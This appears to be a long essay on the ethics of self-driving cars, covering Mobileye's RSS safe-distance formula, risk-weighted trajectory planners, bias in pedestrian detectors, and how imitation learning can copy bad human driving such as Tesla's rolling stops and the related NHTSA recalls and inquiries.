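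Where the law leaves a choice open, supporters of this approach would let owners choose. A few settings can do some of this, such as Tesla's option to set the distance the car keeps from the vehicle ahead. But research on pensions, organ donation and consumer technology shows that most people accept the default, even when it is easy to change, so a long menu of moral settings would go largely unused.

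The ethics bot would choose the car's settings for its owner. It would analyse thousands of records of the owner's actions, from the internet and personal devices, much as advertisers do to work out what someone might buy. If the owner buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the bot might infer a strong concern for the environment. It would then have the car choose cleaner fuel, run the air conditioning only in hot weather and switch off its engine at stops. The proponents' working example is the Nest thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then sets the temperature to suit it. They admit that ethics bots for harder questions are still a research agenda and that nobody can buy one yet.

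This proposal closely resembles the bottom-up learning they had just rejected, and they anticipate the objection. They reply that the bot only reads the owner's preferences and passes them on, which doesn't make the car a moral agent. They add that the bot works only where the law leaves people free to choose, so an owner who speeds past schools could not teach the car to do so.

Despite both points, the bot is still a bottom-up learner because it learns by observing what a person does, which is how they define the approach. The legal limit is a good safeguard, but it restricts only what the bot may learn, not how it learns. A supporter of bottom-up ethics could accept the same limit, as Goodall did when he constrained his neural network with written rules. The bot also faces the is-ought gap, since owners may not always do what they think is right. For example, a person may drive a Prius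 because of a long commute and keep the heating low because of the bill.

The boundary between law and personal choice is a more serious problem. Etzioni and Etzioni say that individuals are free to make only those choices that society has judged, rightly or wrongly, not to be significantly harmful. That is plausible for fuel and air conditioning. But they also discuss yielding to pedestrians, which the law requires in many circumstances, and there the ethics bot would decide whether to keep close to the legal limit or leave a wide margin. The pedestrian bears the risk of a narrow margin and has no say in whose car comes down the street. Legislators may have left the margin open because they trusted drivers to use their judgement, not because they had decided that any margin was harmless.

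For the rare cases that neither law nor the bot covers, they would have the car choose at random who gets hurt, with no-fault insurance to compensate the victims. If a situation recurs, they would have people update the law or the bot to cover it. Random choice has some appeal, because it gives everyone involved an equal risk and stops manufacturers from quietly favouring their customers. But it ignores how many people would be hurt. If a car must hit either one person or five, a coin toss leads to three deaths on average, while always choosing the smaller group leads to one. Giving everyone an equal chance is itself a controversial moral principle. Nor does a random choice make the engineering easier, as the car must still recognise its options and who is in the way. Goodall's fallback of braking and trying to avoid the collision is simpler and will often make the crash less severe for whoever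 is in it.

### Turning a duty of care into a distance

Basing a car's decisions on the law works well when the law is precise. The rule for a stop sign, for example, is easy to program. But much of driving comes under the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what was reasonable after an accident, but a car needs a standard it can apply beforehand.

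In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to express the duty mathematically. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They wanted a written model partly because test driving alone can't prove that a car is safe enough. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take a billion hours of driving, or roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

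RSS rests on five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take right of way that other drivers haven't given it. It must be careful where it can't see well. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even if this means crossing a lane line that it would normally have to respect.

The rule against hitting another car from behind becomes a minimum distance. Imagine the worst case that the rear car has to allow for. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment, before it brakes less hard than the front car did. The gap is safe if the two cars still don't touch. For cars travelling in the same direction, it must be at least

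d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its stopping distance and the last the front car's stopping distance.

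Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaching 21 metres per second. It then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s² and needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s² and stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

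Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* compares its formula with the two-second rule that people learn as new drivers. At this speed, two seconds is 40 metres, so the formula and the rule of thumb nearly agree. But that is only because of the values in the example:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
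| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap becomes too small, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and then must brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. They prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b_max*. If every road user kept to the model, there would be no accidents.

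Because the rule is explicit, outsiders can check it. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation that an engineer at another company had spotted. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and carried the proof over to working code. Nobody can yet check an end-to-end model's following distance this way.

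However, the proof holds only if its assumptions do. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* says that a car using the model will "never cause an accident", and predicts that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of cars with human drivers. Mobileye sells the technology, and "cause" means breaking the model's own rules. A car that misjudges the distance ahead, or follows someone who brakes harder than b_max, can still crash. RSS also gives little help when harm is unavoidable, because the duty to avoid an accident applies only when the car can do so without causing another.

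### Who should choose the numbers

The formula turns the vague question of reasonable care into four numbers, but somebody still has to choose them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise between safety and usefulness. Traffic can't flow normally if cars are programmed to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, but some will crash if they assume that it will only ever brake gently. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving and permitting assertive driving, and points out that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

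Observation can help with part of this. Certad Hernandez, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used recordings of real traffic to find limits on how other road users can be expected to move. But recordings can't determine how cautious to be. Suppose they show that one hard stop in 1,000 exceeds 8 m/s² and one in 100,000 exceeds 9. Planning for 9 instead of 8 adds just under three metres to the gap in the example. Whether the extra safety is worth three more metres of road for every car is a value judgement. Having people set the standard and using observation for the braking data follows the division of labour that Kim and colleagues proposed.

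Manufacturers know best how quickly their own cars respond and how hard they can brake. However, they have a commercial reason to keep gaps short, since passengers dislike a slow car that others keep cutting in front of. Owners would get a shorter journey, but the people in the car ahead would share the danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, allowing different ones for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, a later essay, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) apply the same reasoning to a car's speed on a residential street lined with parked vehicles, where a child might run out. They say the compromise between speed and safety must be transparent so that society can have a say in it. The essay also attacks end-to-end driving, a rival to Mobileye's own approach, but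 the argument doesn't depend on whose product is better.

Standards bodies have taken up the framework without setting its numerical values. According to the working group at IEEE, an engineering association, its 2022 standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), recommends ways to find values for them. A manufacturer that follows both still has a good deal of freedom in choosing those values.

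A regulator could set the minimum gap and let owners lengthen it. This would keep the mix of law and personal choice that Etzioni and Etzioni wanted, but with a safer limit. An ethics bot that misjudged its owner's preferences could then make the car too cautious, but it could not put the people in front at greater risk than the law allows.

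## The case that ordinary driving is already ethical

A minimum following distance determines how much danger the people in front must accept so that the passengers behind can arrive sooner. Some philosophers and engineers think nearly every driving decision involves this kind of trade-off. How fast a car passes a school, how much room it leaves a cyclist and when it gives way all affect who is likely to get hurt. If this view is right, driving has very few of the "non-ethical aspects" that Etzioni and Etzioni agreed cars could learn from people.

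### Ten seconds outside a school

Suppose a child steps into the road outside a school, ten metres in front of a car. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 30 kilometres per hour, it stops after 8.5 metres. At 50, it hits the child at about 43 kilometres per hour. Over 200 metres, driving at the lower speed adds just under ten seconds to the passengers' journey.

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, discusses such cases in The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*. He had expected the engineers to debate whose life a car should save, and was surprised that they spent their meetings on how it should approach a crosswalk. He came to think this was the harder problem. Any car moving faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is too slow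 to be practical, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

Human drivers weigh safety against other goals by feel, and each driver's habits affect relatively few people. A manufacturer makes that choice for every car that runs its software, which is why Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy." *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) makes the same point about a crosswalk with poor visibility, where a driver can judge each approach as it comes but a manufacturer has to fix the balance between pedestrian safety and traffic flow for all its cars.

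Goodall recommends treating such choices as risk management, which extends his crash formula to ordinary driving by considering both how bad each outcome is and how likely it is. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation advised planners to value an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30 and the prevention of one death at $9.4 million. At those values, delaying a car with one passenger by ten seconds costs about 3.7 cents, so slowing down past the school is worthwhile if it saves at least one life in every 250 million trips.

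Investigators can check a calculation like this after a crash, and regulators can change the values in it. But the calculation leaves out who gains and who loses. The passenger gets the ten seconds, while the child bears a risk they never agreed to.

Goodall shows that the same problem affects even lane-keeping, the usual example of a purely technical skill. A 2014 patent by Dolgov and Urmson describes a car travelling between a large truck and a small car. To reduce the overall danger, it moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, this would give people in small cars slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer.

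### Values as costs and constraints

Engineers already have a language for such priorities. As Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain, a common kind of controller gives each possible path a cost and chooses the cheapest. A simple version is

J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle).

Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from its path. Engineers could likewise add a term that penalizes passing close to pedestrians. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated ambulance might give people a wider margin than other vehicles do, while a taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort.

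The costs in a car's controller can be compared to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Constraints, which are limits the controller may not cross whatever the benefit, correspond to rule-based ethics. A constraint against hitting pedestrians means no amount of smooth steering can compensate for a collision.

Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, so engineers use soft constraints, which hold whenever possible and otherwise add a very large penalty. The relative sizes of the penalties determine which constraint the car violates. Gerdes and Thornton propose that a car give priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. They would not have it estimate injuries, because its sensors supply too little information. Goodall objects that a car following such a ranking might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another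 vehicle, even if braking would lead to a much milder crash.

The choice between a cost and a constraint also matters when nobody is about to crash. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, becoming an obstacle itself. If crossing the centre line has a low cost, as it might in a passing zone, the car passes the obstacle on the left when no traffic is coming. If the other lane is too dangerous, it can use the shoulder.

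### A planner that calculates everyone's risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) went further and built the division of risk into the planning software. At every step, their planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to each road user. Risk is p × H, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network supplies p by forecasting where other road users may go and how uncertain each forecast is.

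Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability of a serious injury, which the team estimated from US crash records. It depends largely on how much the collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist doing 5, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The harm model also separates people inside vehicles from unprotected people such as cyclists. The team left out age, gender and damage to property.

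The planner takes the highest value of p × H along a path as that path's risk to a given person. It rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path is above it. For the remaining paths, it adds together the costs of risk, discomfort and lost time. If no path is acceptable, it ignores comfort and time and considers only risk. The cost of risk is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

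where each w is a weight and the other terms stand for four principles:

- J_B is the average risk to all road users, so minimising it minimises the total.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which is zero if everyone faces the same risk.
- J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The team took this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.
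- J_R reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

### Half a metre of clearance

The following example uses invented numbers. A car is about to overtake a cyclist on a two-lane road and can leave either 1 metre or 1.5 metres. The wider gap takes it closer to the oncoming lane. In 100 million such manoeuvres, cars leaving 1 metre would hit 320 cyclists and 20 oncoming vehicles. Cars leaving 1.5 metres would hit 120 cyclists and 150 oncoming vehicles. If every collision has a harm of 0.5 for the cyclist, or for both the oncoming driver and the car's own passenger, the risks per 100 million manoeuvres are:

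| | 1 metre | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 160 | 60 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 10 | 75 |
| Risk to car's passenger | 10 | 75 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 60 | 70 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 100 | 10 |

The extra half-metre removes 100 units of risk from the cyclist and adds 65 to each of the other two people. A planner that minimised total risk or protected only its own passenger would leave 1 metre. A planner that weighted the average and the difference equally would leave 1.5 metres, since 70 + 10 is less than 60 + 100. The worst possible harm is the same at both distances, so J_M does not favour either.

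The maximum acceptable risk can also change the outcome. At a limit of 100, the car may overtake only with the wider gap. At a limit of 50, it must wait behind the cyclist, which delays its passenger. Better sensors would give more accurate collision probabilities, but they would not show which limit is right.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one that considered only risk to the car, and with a standard one that did not consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and the team designed others to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed movements and did not react to the car.

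Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group. The selfish and ethical planners, which both accounted for risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put much less risk on other people than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. The team describes this as moving risk from vulnerable people to the car, which helps those people more than it harms the car's passengers.

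The simulated accidents give weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and the selfish planner. The team attributes this to inaccuracies in its risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are reasonable, but the accidents are a better test than the calculated risk, because a planner designed to reduce that risk should score well on it even if the calculation doesn't match what happens on the road. As of February 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Munich had validated the planner only in simulation, but they planned to try it in a research car (TUM, 2023).

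*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) identifies a problem with existing planners, which calculate risk from the car's information even though other road users have different information. A car may have detected a cyclist and planned to pass her safely, but she may swerve because she cannot tell what it will do. In tests with a planner that could switch between viewpoints, the calculated risk generally differed between other people's perspectives and the car's. The car also drove more cautiously when others would find its plans hard to predict. A planner can therefore distribute risk evenly by its own figures and still leave the cyclist worse off than those figures suggest.

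### Whom the detector misses

These principles cannot protect a pedestrian the car has not detected, because the planner calculates no risk for that person. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warn in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that learned correlations with gender, age or health could lead a car to put more risk on some pedestrians than on others. This could happen unintentionally if the perception software detects some people less reliably.

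For example, if a tenth of the pedestrians in a test are children, a detector with an overall miss rate of 12% might miss 10% of the adults and 30% of the children.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested for gaps like this by having annotators sort pedestrians in photographs from a large driving dataset into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. Standard detectors were about five percentage points less accurate, on average, for the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the gap.

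A larger test found clear evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults, but weaker evidence of a gap by skin tone. Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight research detectors on 8,311 images, with about 20,000 labels for age but only about 3,500 for skin tone. In the first version of their paper, in 2023, the detectors did nearly 20 percentage points better on adults than on children, and about 7.5 points better on lighter-skinned than on darker-skinned people. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, again reported a gap of about 20 points for children, but no longer listed skin tone among its main findings.

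These percentages come from testing detectors on single camera images, so they are not crash rates. A moving car's cameras capture a pedestrian many times as it approaches, and many driverless cars also use radar and lasers. Children are smaller than adults and cover fewer pixels at the same distance, which may explain part of the gap but doesn't make it less dangerous. Engineers could collect more pictures of children, or have the car accept less certain detections near schools and brake for more false alarms. The second option requires another decision about risk, which is how many extra false alarms to accept in order to miss one fewer child.

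### What a car learns without anyone choosing it

A car distributes risk among road users even if its software contains no ethical formula. If the drivers in its demonstrations pass cyclists at 1 metre, a policy trained by behavioural cloning will do the same and reproduce the risks in the 1-metre column of the table. If those drivers give way less often to some pedestrians than to others, the policy can learn that too, and the engineers may never have discussed either habit.

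Reinforcement learning lets engineers choose which risks a car learns to avoid, but they can make that choice without noticing. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a learner with two settings. In ethical mode, training penalises risk to everyone on the road and large differences in risk between people. In selfish mode, it penalises only risk to the car. For the ethical mode, the researchers also chose to treat all road users equally, although they could have given pedestrians and cyclists extra protection. An engineer who never thought about ethics and penalised only damage to the car would build something close to the selfish mode.

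Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, focuses on the objectives that engineers give a car. A car that learns from rewards cannot find the right answer to a moral dilemma unless someone has specified what counts as right. Roff thinks it is absurd to say that the car has a moral duty not to kill, but sensible to question the people who chose its objectives.

Etzioni and Etzioni could reply that distributing risk is not the same as learning ethics. A speed bump also shifts risk from pedestrians to drivers, but it has no values. This is a fair point about the word "learning", since copying a one-metre gap does not require understanding why the gap matters. But they used the success of learned driving as an example of learning that does not involve ethics, and learning how close to pass a cyclist does involve ethics.

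This also gives little support to bottom-up ethics, because drivers' way of sharing risk may be unfair even though cars have already learned it. Himmelreich says imitating human drivers "isn't a solution", partly because engineers would still be making far-reaching decisions about safety and mobility for everyone.

### How much the law settles

The most natural objection is that the law already settles most of these questions, and that the rest are matters of taste or engineering. This is correct for many settings. Speed limits, for example, reflect a public decision about how much danger to accept for faster travel. Some countries also regulate how closely drivers may pass cyclists. Germany requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres in town, so a car there could not legally choose the one-metre gap in the cyclist example.

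Matters of taste are choices that affect only people who have agreed to them, such as how gently the car pulls away from an empty kerb. Forecasting how much a cyclist will wobble is engineering, because engineers can check the forecast against what cyclists do. Calling such work ethics would only make the real value judgements harder to find.

A speed limit sets a maximum, but it does not specify how far below it a car should drive when parked vans hide the pavement. People also don't expect drivers to follow every traffic rule rigidly. Gerdes and Thornton point out that drivers cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle, and that Google programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer. They suggest making collision avoidance a constraint and treating traffic laws as costs, though they admit that a machine programmed to bend the law is unsettling. Etzioni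 and Etzioni want cars that break the law taken off the road, so a car following their rule would have to wait behind a double-parked vehicle until its driver came back.

The law can also create unfair incentives. In the United States, damages for an injury or death depend partly on the victim's lost income. A manufacturer that wanted to limit its costs would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. That could be legal, and engineers could implement it with a single weight, but it is plainly an ethical choice as well as a technical one.

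Geisslinger and colleagues don't fix the weights or the maximum acceptable risk in their planner. They want all road users to agree on these values, but also suggest that they might differ between countries, cultures or even individuals. Letting owners set the weight on comfort makes sense, but letting them set the weight on equality would raise the same problem as letting an ethics bot choose the margin for pedestrians.

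## Whether human driving is a standard worth copying

Engineers who don't want to decide how to weigh comfort, delay and danger can train a car on recordings of human drivers and let it distribute risk as those drivers did. Whether this is acceptable depends on how people drive and on how training turns many drivers' habits into one car's behaviour.

### What the training objective rewards

An end-to-end model that learns by imitation typically tries to maximise

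P(y | x),

where x is the video up to the present moment and y is the path the human driver took next. Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, object that this objective favours "common & incorrect" driving over "rare & correct" driving. Mobileye sells a rival design that combines separately trained parts with written rules, so it has a commercial interest in the objection. But anyone can check the mathematics.

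Their first example is that most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely. Suppose that in 100 recordings at an empty junction, 95 drivers roll over the line at 5 mph and five stop. If a model gives rolling a probability of q, its average score is

0.95 × ln(q) + 0.05 × ln(1 − q),

which is highest, at about −0.20, when q is 0.95. A model that expected 95% of drivers to stop would score −2.85, and training would push it back towards rolling. Adding more recordings of similar drivers would only make the estimate of 95% more precise.

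The car's behaviour then depends on how its software turns the recorded actions into a single one:

| How the software chooses | How often the car rolls | Speed at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an action at random, using the learned probabilities | 95% of the time | 5 mph when it rolls |
| Averages the drivers' actions | Always | 4.75 mph |
| Takes the most likely action | Always | 5 mph |

If 95 drivers in 100 share a bad habit, a car that always takes the most likely action will repeat it every time, and so drive worse than the drivers as a group. Training on squared error instead teaches the car the average of the drivers' actions, which can be an action nobody took. If half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the branch.

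"Common" here means common in a particular situation. If the same drivers nearly always stop when a pedestrian is waiting, a policy can learn that too. Some practices are safe partly because they are common, as when drivers on a main road expect others to push in and leave room for them. The objection is strongest for habits that put people at risk even when everyone expects them.

### How people drive

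Speeding is one such habit. In 2023 the UK Department for Transport measured car speeds where traffic was flowing freely. About 45% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways, and nearly as many did on roads with a 30 mph limit.

Drivers also follow one another closely. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologists Meirav Taieb-Maimon and David Shinar had 30 people follow a car on a real highway. The smallest gap the drivers considered safe averaged about 0.7 seconds, and the gap they considered comfortable averaged about one second. At 20 metres per second, 0.7 seconds is 14 metres, roughly a third of the gap that Mobileye's RSS formula required at that speed in the earlier example.

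Drivers seem to rarely come to a full stop at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's driving software, said that only 0.5% of people do, according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023). The figure depends heavily on how a stop is defined. A car creeping forward at a quarter of a mile per hour would fail a strict test, although most onlookers would say it had stopped.

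Some bad driving habits affect some people more than others. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, yield differently to Black and white pedestrians. Three Black men and three white men, similar in age and build and dressed alike, approached the same marked crossing, which had no traffic lights. Over 88 crossings involving 173 drivers, about twice as many cars passed the Black men before one yielded, and the Black men waited 32% longer on average than the white men.

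This experiment involved six pedestrians in one city, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But because the men used the same crossing in the same way, the experiment is better evidence of bias than crash statistics, which also reflect where people live and how much they walk.

A car could copy this bias, depending on what its policy receives as input. An end-to-end model trained on camera images could learn to respond to skin colour. ChauffeurNet, Waymo's early planner, represented every pedestrian as a plain box, so it couldn't respond to skin colour directly. It might still have learned to yield less on certain streets if human drivers yielded less there.

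### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving or FSD, has rolled through stop signs for two reasons. The behaviour that led to a 2022 recall was programmed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, says the company released a "rolling stop" function in October 2020. If the owner had switched it on, a car could cross a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, provided that every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and there was no relevant traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any of these conditions was not met, the car stopped.

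Tesla disabled the function in 53,822 cars. It knew of no related crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). The engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but the car did not learn the behaviour from recordings, so the recall is evidence about what engineers are willing to write into a car.

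A year later, the regulator pressed Tesla into a much larger recall, of 362,758 cars, again partly because the cars didn't always stop completely. Fortune (2023) reported that they also didn't always obey speed limits. The software still relied heavily on hand-written code.

Version 12 of Tesla's software, which Musk demonstrated in August 2023, learned to make rolling stops. He said it had no line of code instructing the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction, the car slowed down, drove over the painted line and carried on. According to Kothari, Musk said Tesla had deliberately trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. This case fits Mobileye's objection, since the system learned the wrong behaviour from ordinary drivers and Tesla had to train it not to copy them.

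### What the US inquiry has found

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas equipped with FSD. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Of these incidents, 44 came from owners' complaints and the rest from crash reports and the media. The most common allegations were that cars ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

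These violations don't look much like ordinary human habits. Some of the cars stopped fully at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red, which few drivers do on purpose. The software may have misread the signal or learned the wrong cue, such as a car moving off in the next lane. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which also suggests that something about the place triggered a fault. The inquiry is evidence that a car trained largely on human driving can break the law, but it is weak evidence that the car learned to do so from lawbreaking drivers.

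The 58 incidents also don't show how often the software breaks the law compared with human drivers. Some complaints may be mistaken, many violations go unreported, and the list doesn't include how far the cars drove.

By December 2025 NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints in its review of traffic violations. Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency then gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions. In March it upgraded a separate inquiry into crashes in poor visibility. In October 2026 La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the traffic review among the company's regulatory problems, and there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed or upgraded it.

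A newer complaint could be a better test of the objection because it involves speeding, which human drivers do all the time. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is three videos and four reported incidents, none of them a crash. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Even if investigators confirm the speeding, they would still have to find out whether the cars learned it from human drivers or Tesla's engineers allowed it.

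### Choosing which drivers to copy

Developers can avoid copying bad driving by deleting bad demonstrations, giving good ones more weight or changing the recorded action to a better one. Tesla had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in *Cars that learn from humans*. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, said the team used human driving only when people "handled a situation well". Labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

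This is a good answer to the claim that a car must learn whatever is common. In the stop-sign example, engineers could count each full stop w times. The model would then give a full stop the probability

5w / (5w + 95).

At w = 19, stopping and rolling through are equally likely, and above that a car that takes the most likely action always stops. A car that averages the two actions would still cross the line at 2.5 mph when w = 19, and a car that picks at random would need w = 1,881 to stop 99 times in 100. Deleting the rolling stops from the training data is simpler and works for all three cars. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) say in *Autonomous decisions* that Tesla had to do this to keep its system from copying them.

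But deleting bad examples leaves gaps in the training data. At Tesla's figure of 0.5%, a million recordings of people approaching stop signs would contain only 5,000 full stops. Many of those drivers probably stopped because another car was crossing or a pedestrian was waiting. The remaining data would therefore include few full stops at empty junctions, and a policy trained on it might learn to stop for the other car instead of the sign. Engineers can collect more examples of full stops at empty junctions, perhaps by paying people to drive carefully.

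Selection also requires someone to decide what good driving is. Recordings of 95 drivers who rolled and five who stopped don't show that the five were right. Tesla took that judgement from traffic law and its regulators. Where the law is vague, labellers or the people who instruct them have to decide. The standard of "a five-star Uber driver" relies on ratings from passengers alone, who may reward a smooth and punctual trip without noticing how close the car came to a cyclist.

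Some faults are also hard to spot one clip at a time. Suppose a labeller watches a driver pass a man at a crossing and decides the driver had too little time to stop. That might be reasonable for any single clip, but if drivers pass twice as often when the man is Black, the pattern appears only when someone compares many clips by race. One way to remove this bias is to record pedestrians' apparent race, which raises privacy concerns, and set a target for how equal the yielding rates should be. Or the developer could reject every clip in which a driver could have stopped for a pedestrian but didn't. This would remove much of the bias without labelling anyone's race, but many drivers don't meet that standard.

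Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that selecting training data moves hand-made rules from the car's software into the preparation of that data. They think errors may be harder to find there, because engineers have established ways of checking software. This is plausible, since an auditor can read the seven conditions for Tesla's rolling stop in a few minutes but would have to watch a great many videos to work out what labellers meant by good driving.

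Mobileye's alternative also needs judgement from outside the data. Its slides present RSS as the part of its system that separates correct from incorrect driving, but the five rules of RSS do not mention stop signs. A car can roll through an empty junction with a clear view without breaking any of them, so Mobileye has to take the requirement to stop from traffic law, as Tesla did. Writing a rule down also does not guarantee that a car will follow it. Waymo's cars have a separate check against traffic law, but in December 2025 the company recalled their software after they had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin.

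Learning from examples is therefore still defensible if people select the examples, but defending it this way means accepting Etzioni and Etzioni's point that watching drivers isn't enough. People have to judge the driving first, much as Goodall proposed.

### Breaking a rule to drive better

Good drivers sometimes break the law, for example by crossing a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle. A labeller who rejected every illegal manoeuvre would delete these examples of good driving, so the law alone isn't enough to filter the training data.

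Tesla's engineers gave this as a reason for using human driving. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* describes a demonstration in which Shroff showed Musk a car weaving through bins, debris and overturned traffic cones, breaking some rules where necessary. Shroff claimed the car would "never get into a collision" in such places, but one successful demonstration cannot establish that. Still, people make sensible exceptions to traffic rules that engineers would struggle to list, and recordings of their driving are a good source of examples.

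In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through a crowd of pedestrians. A person might mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass or to save a minute in traffic, and the recorded paths could look almost identical. Someone labelling the recordings would have to notice the ambulance and decide whether it justified the risk to anyone walking there.

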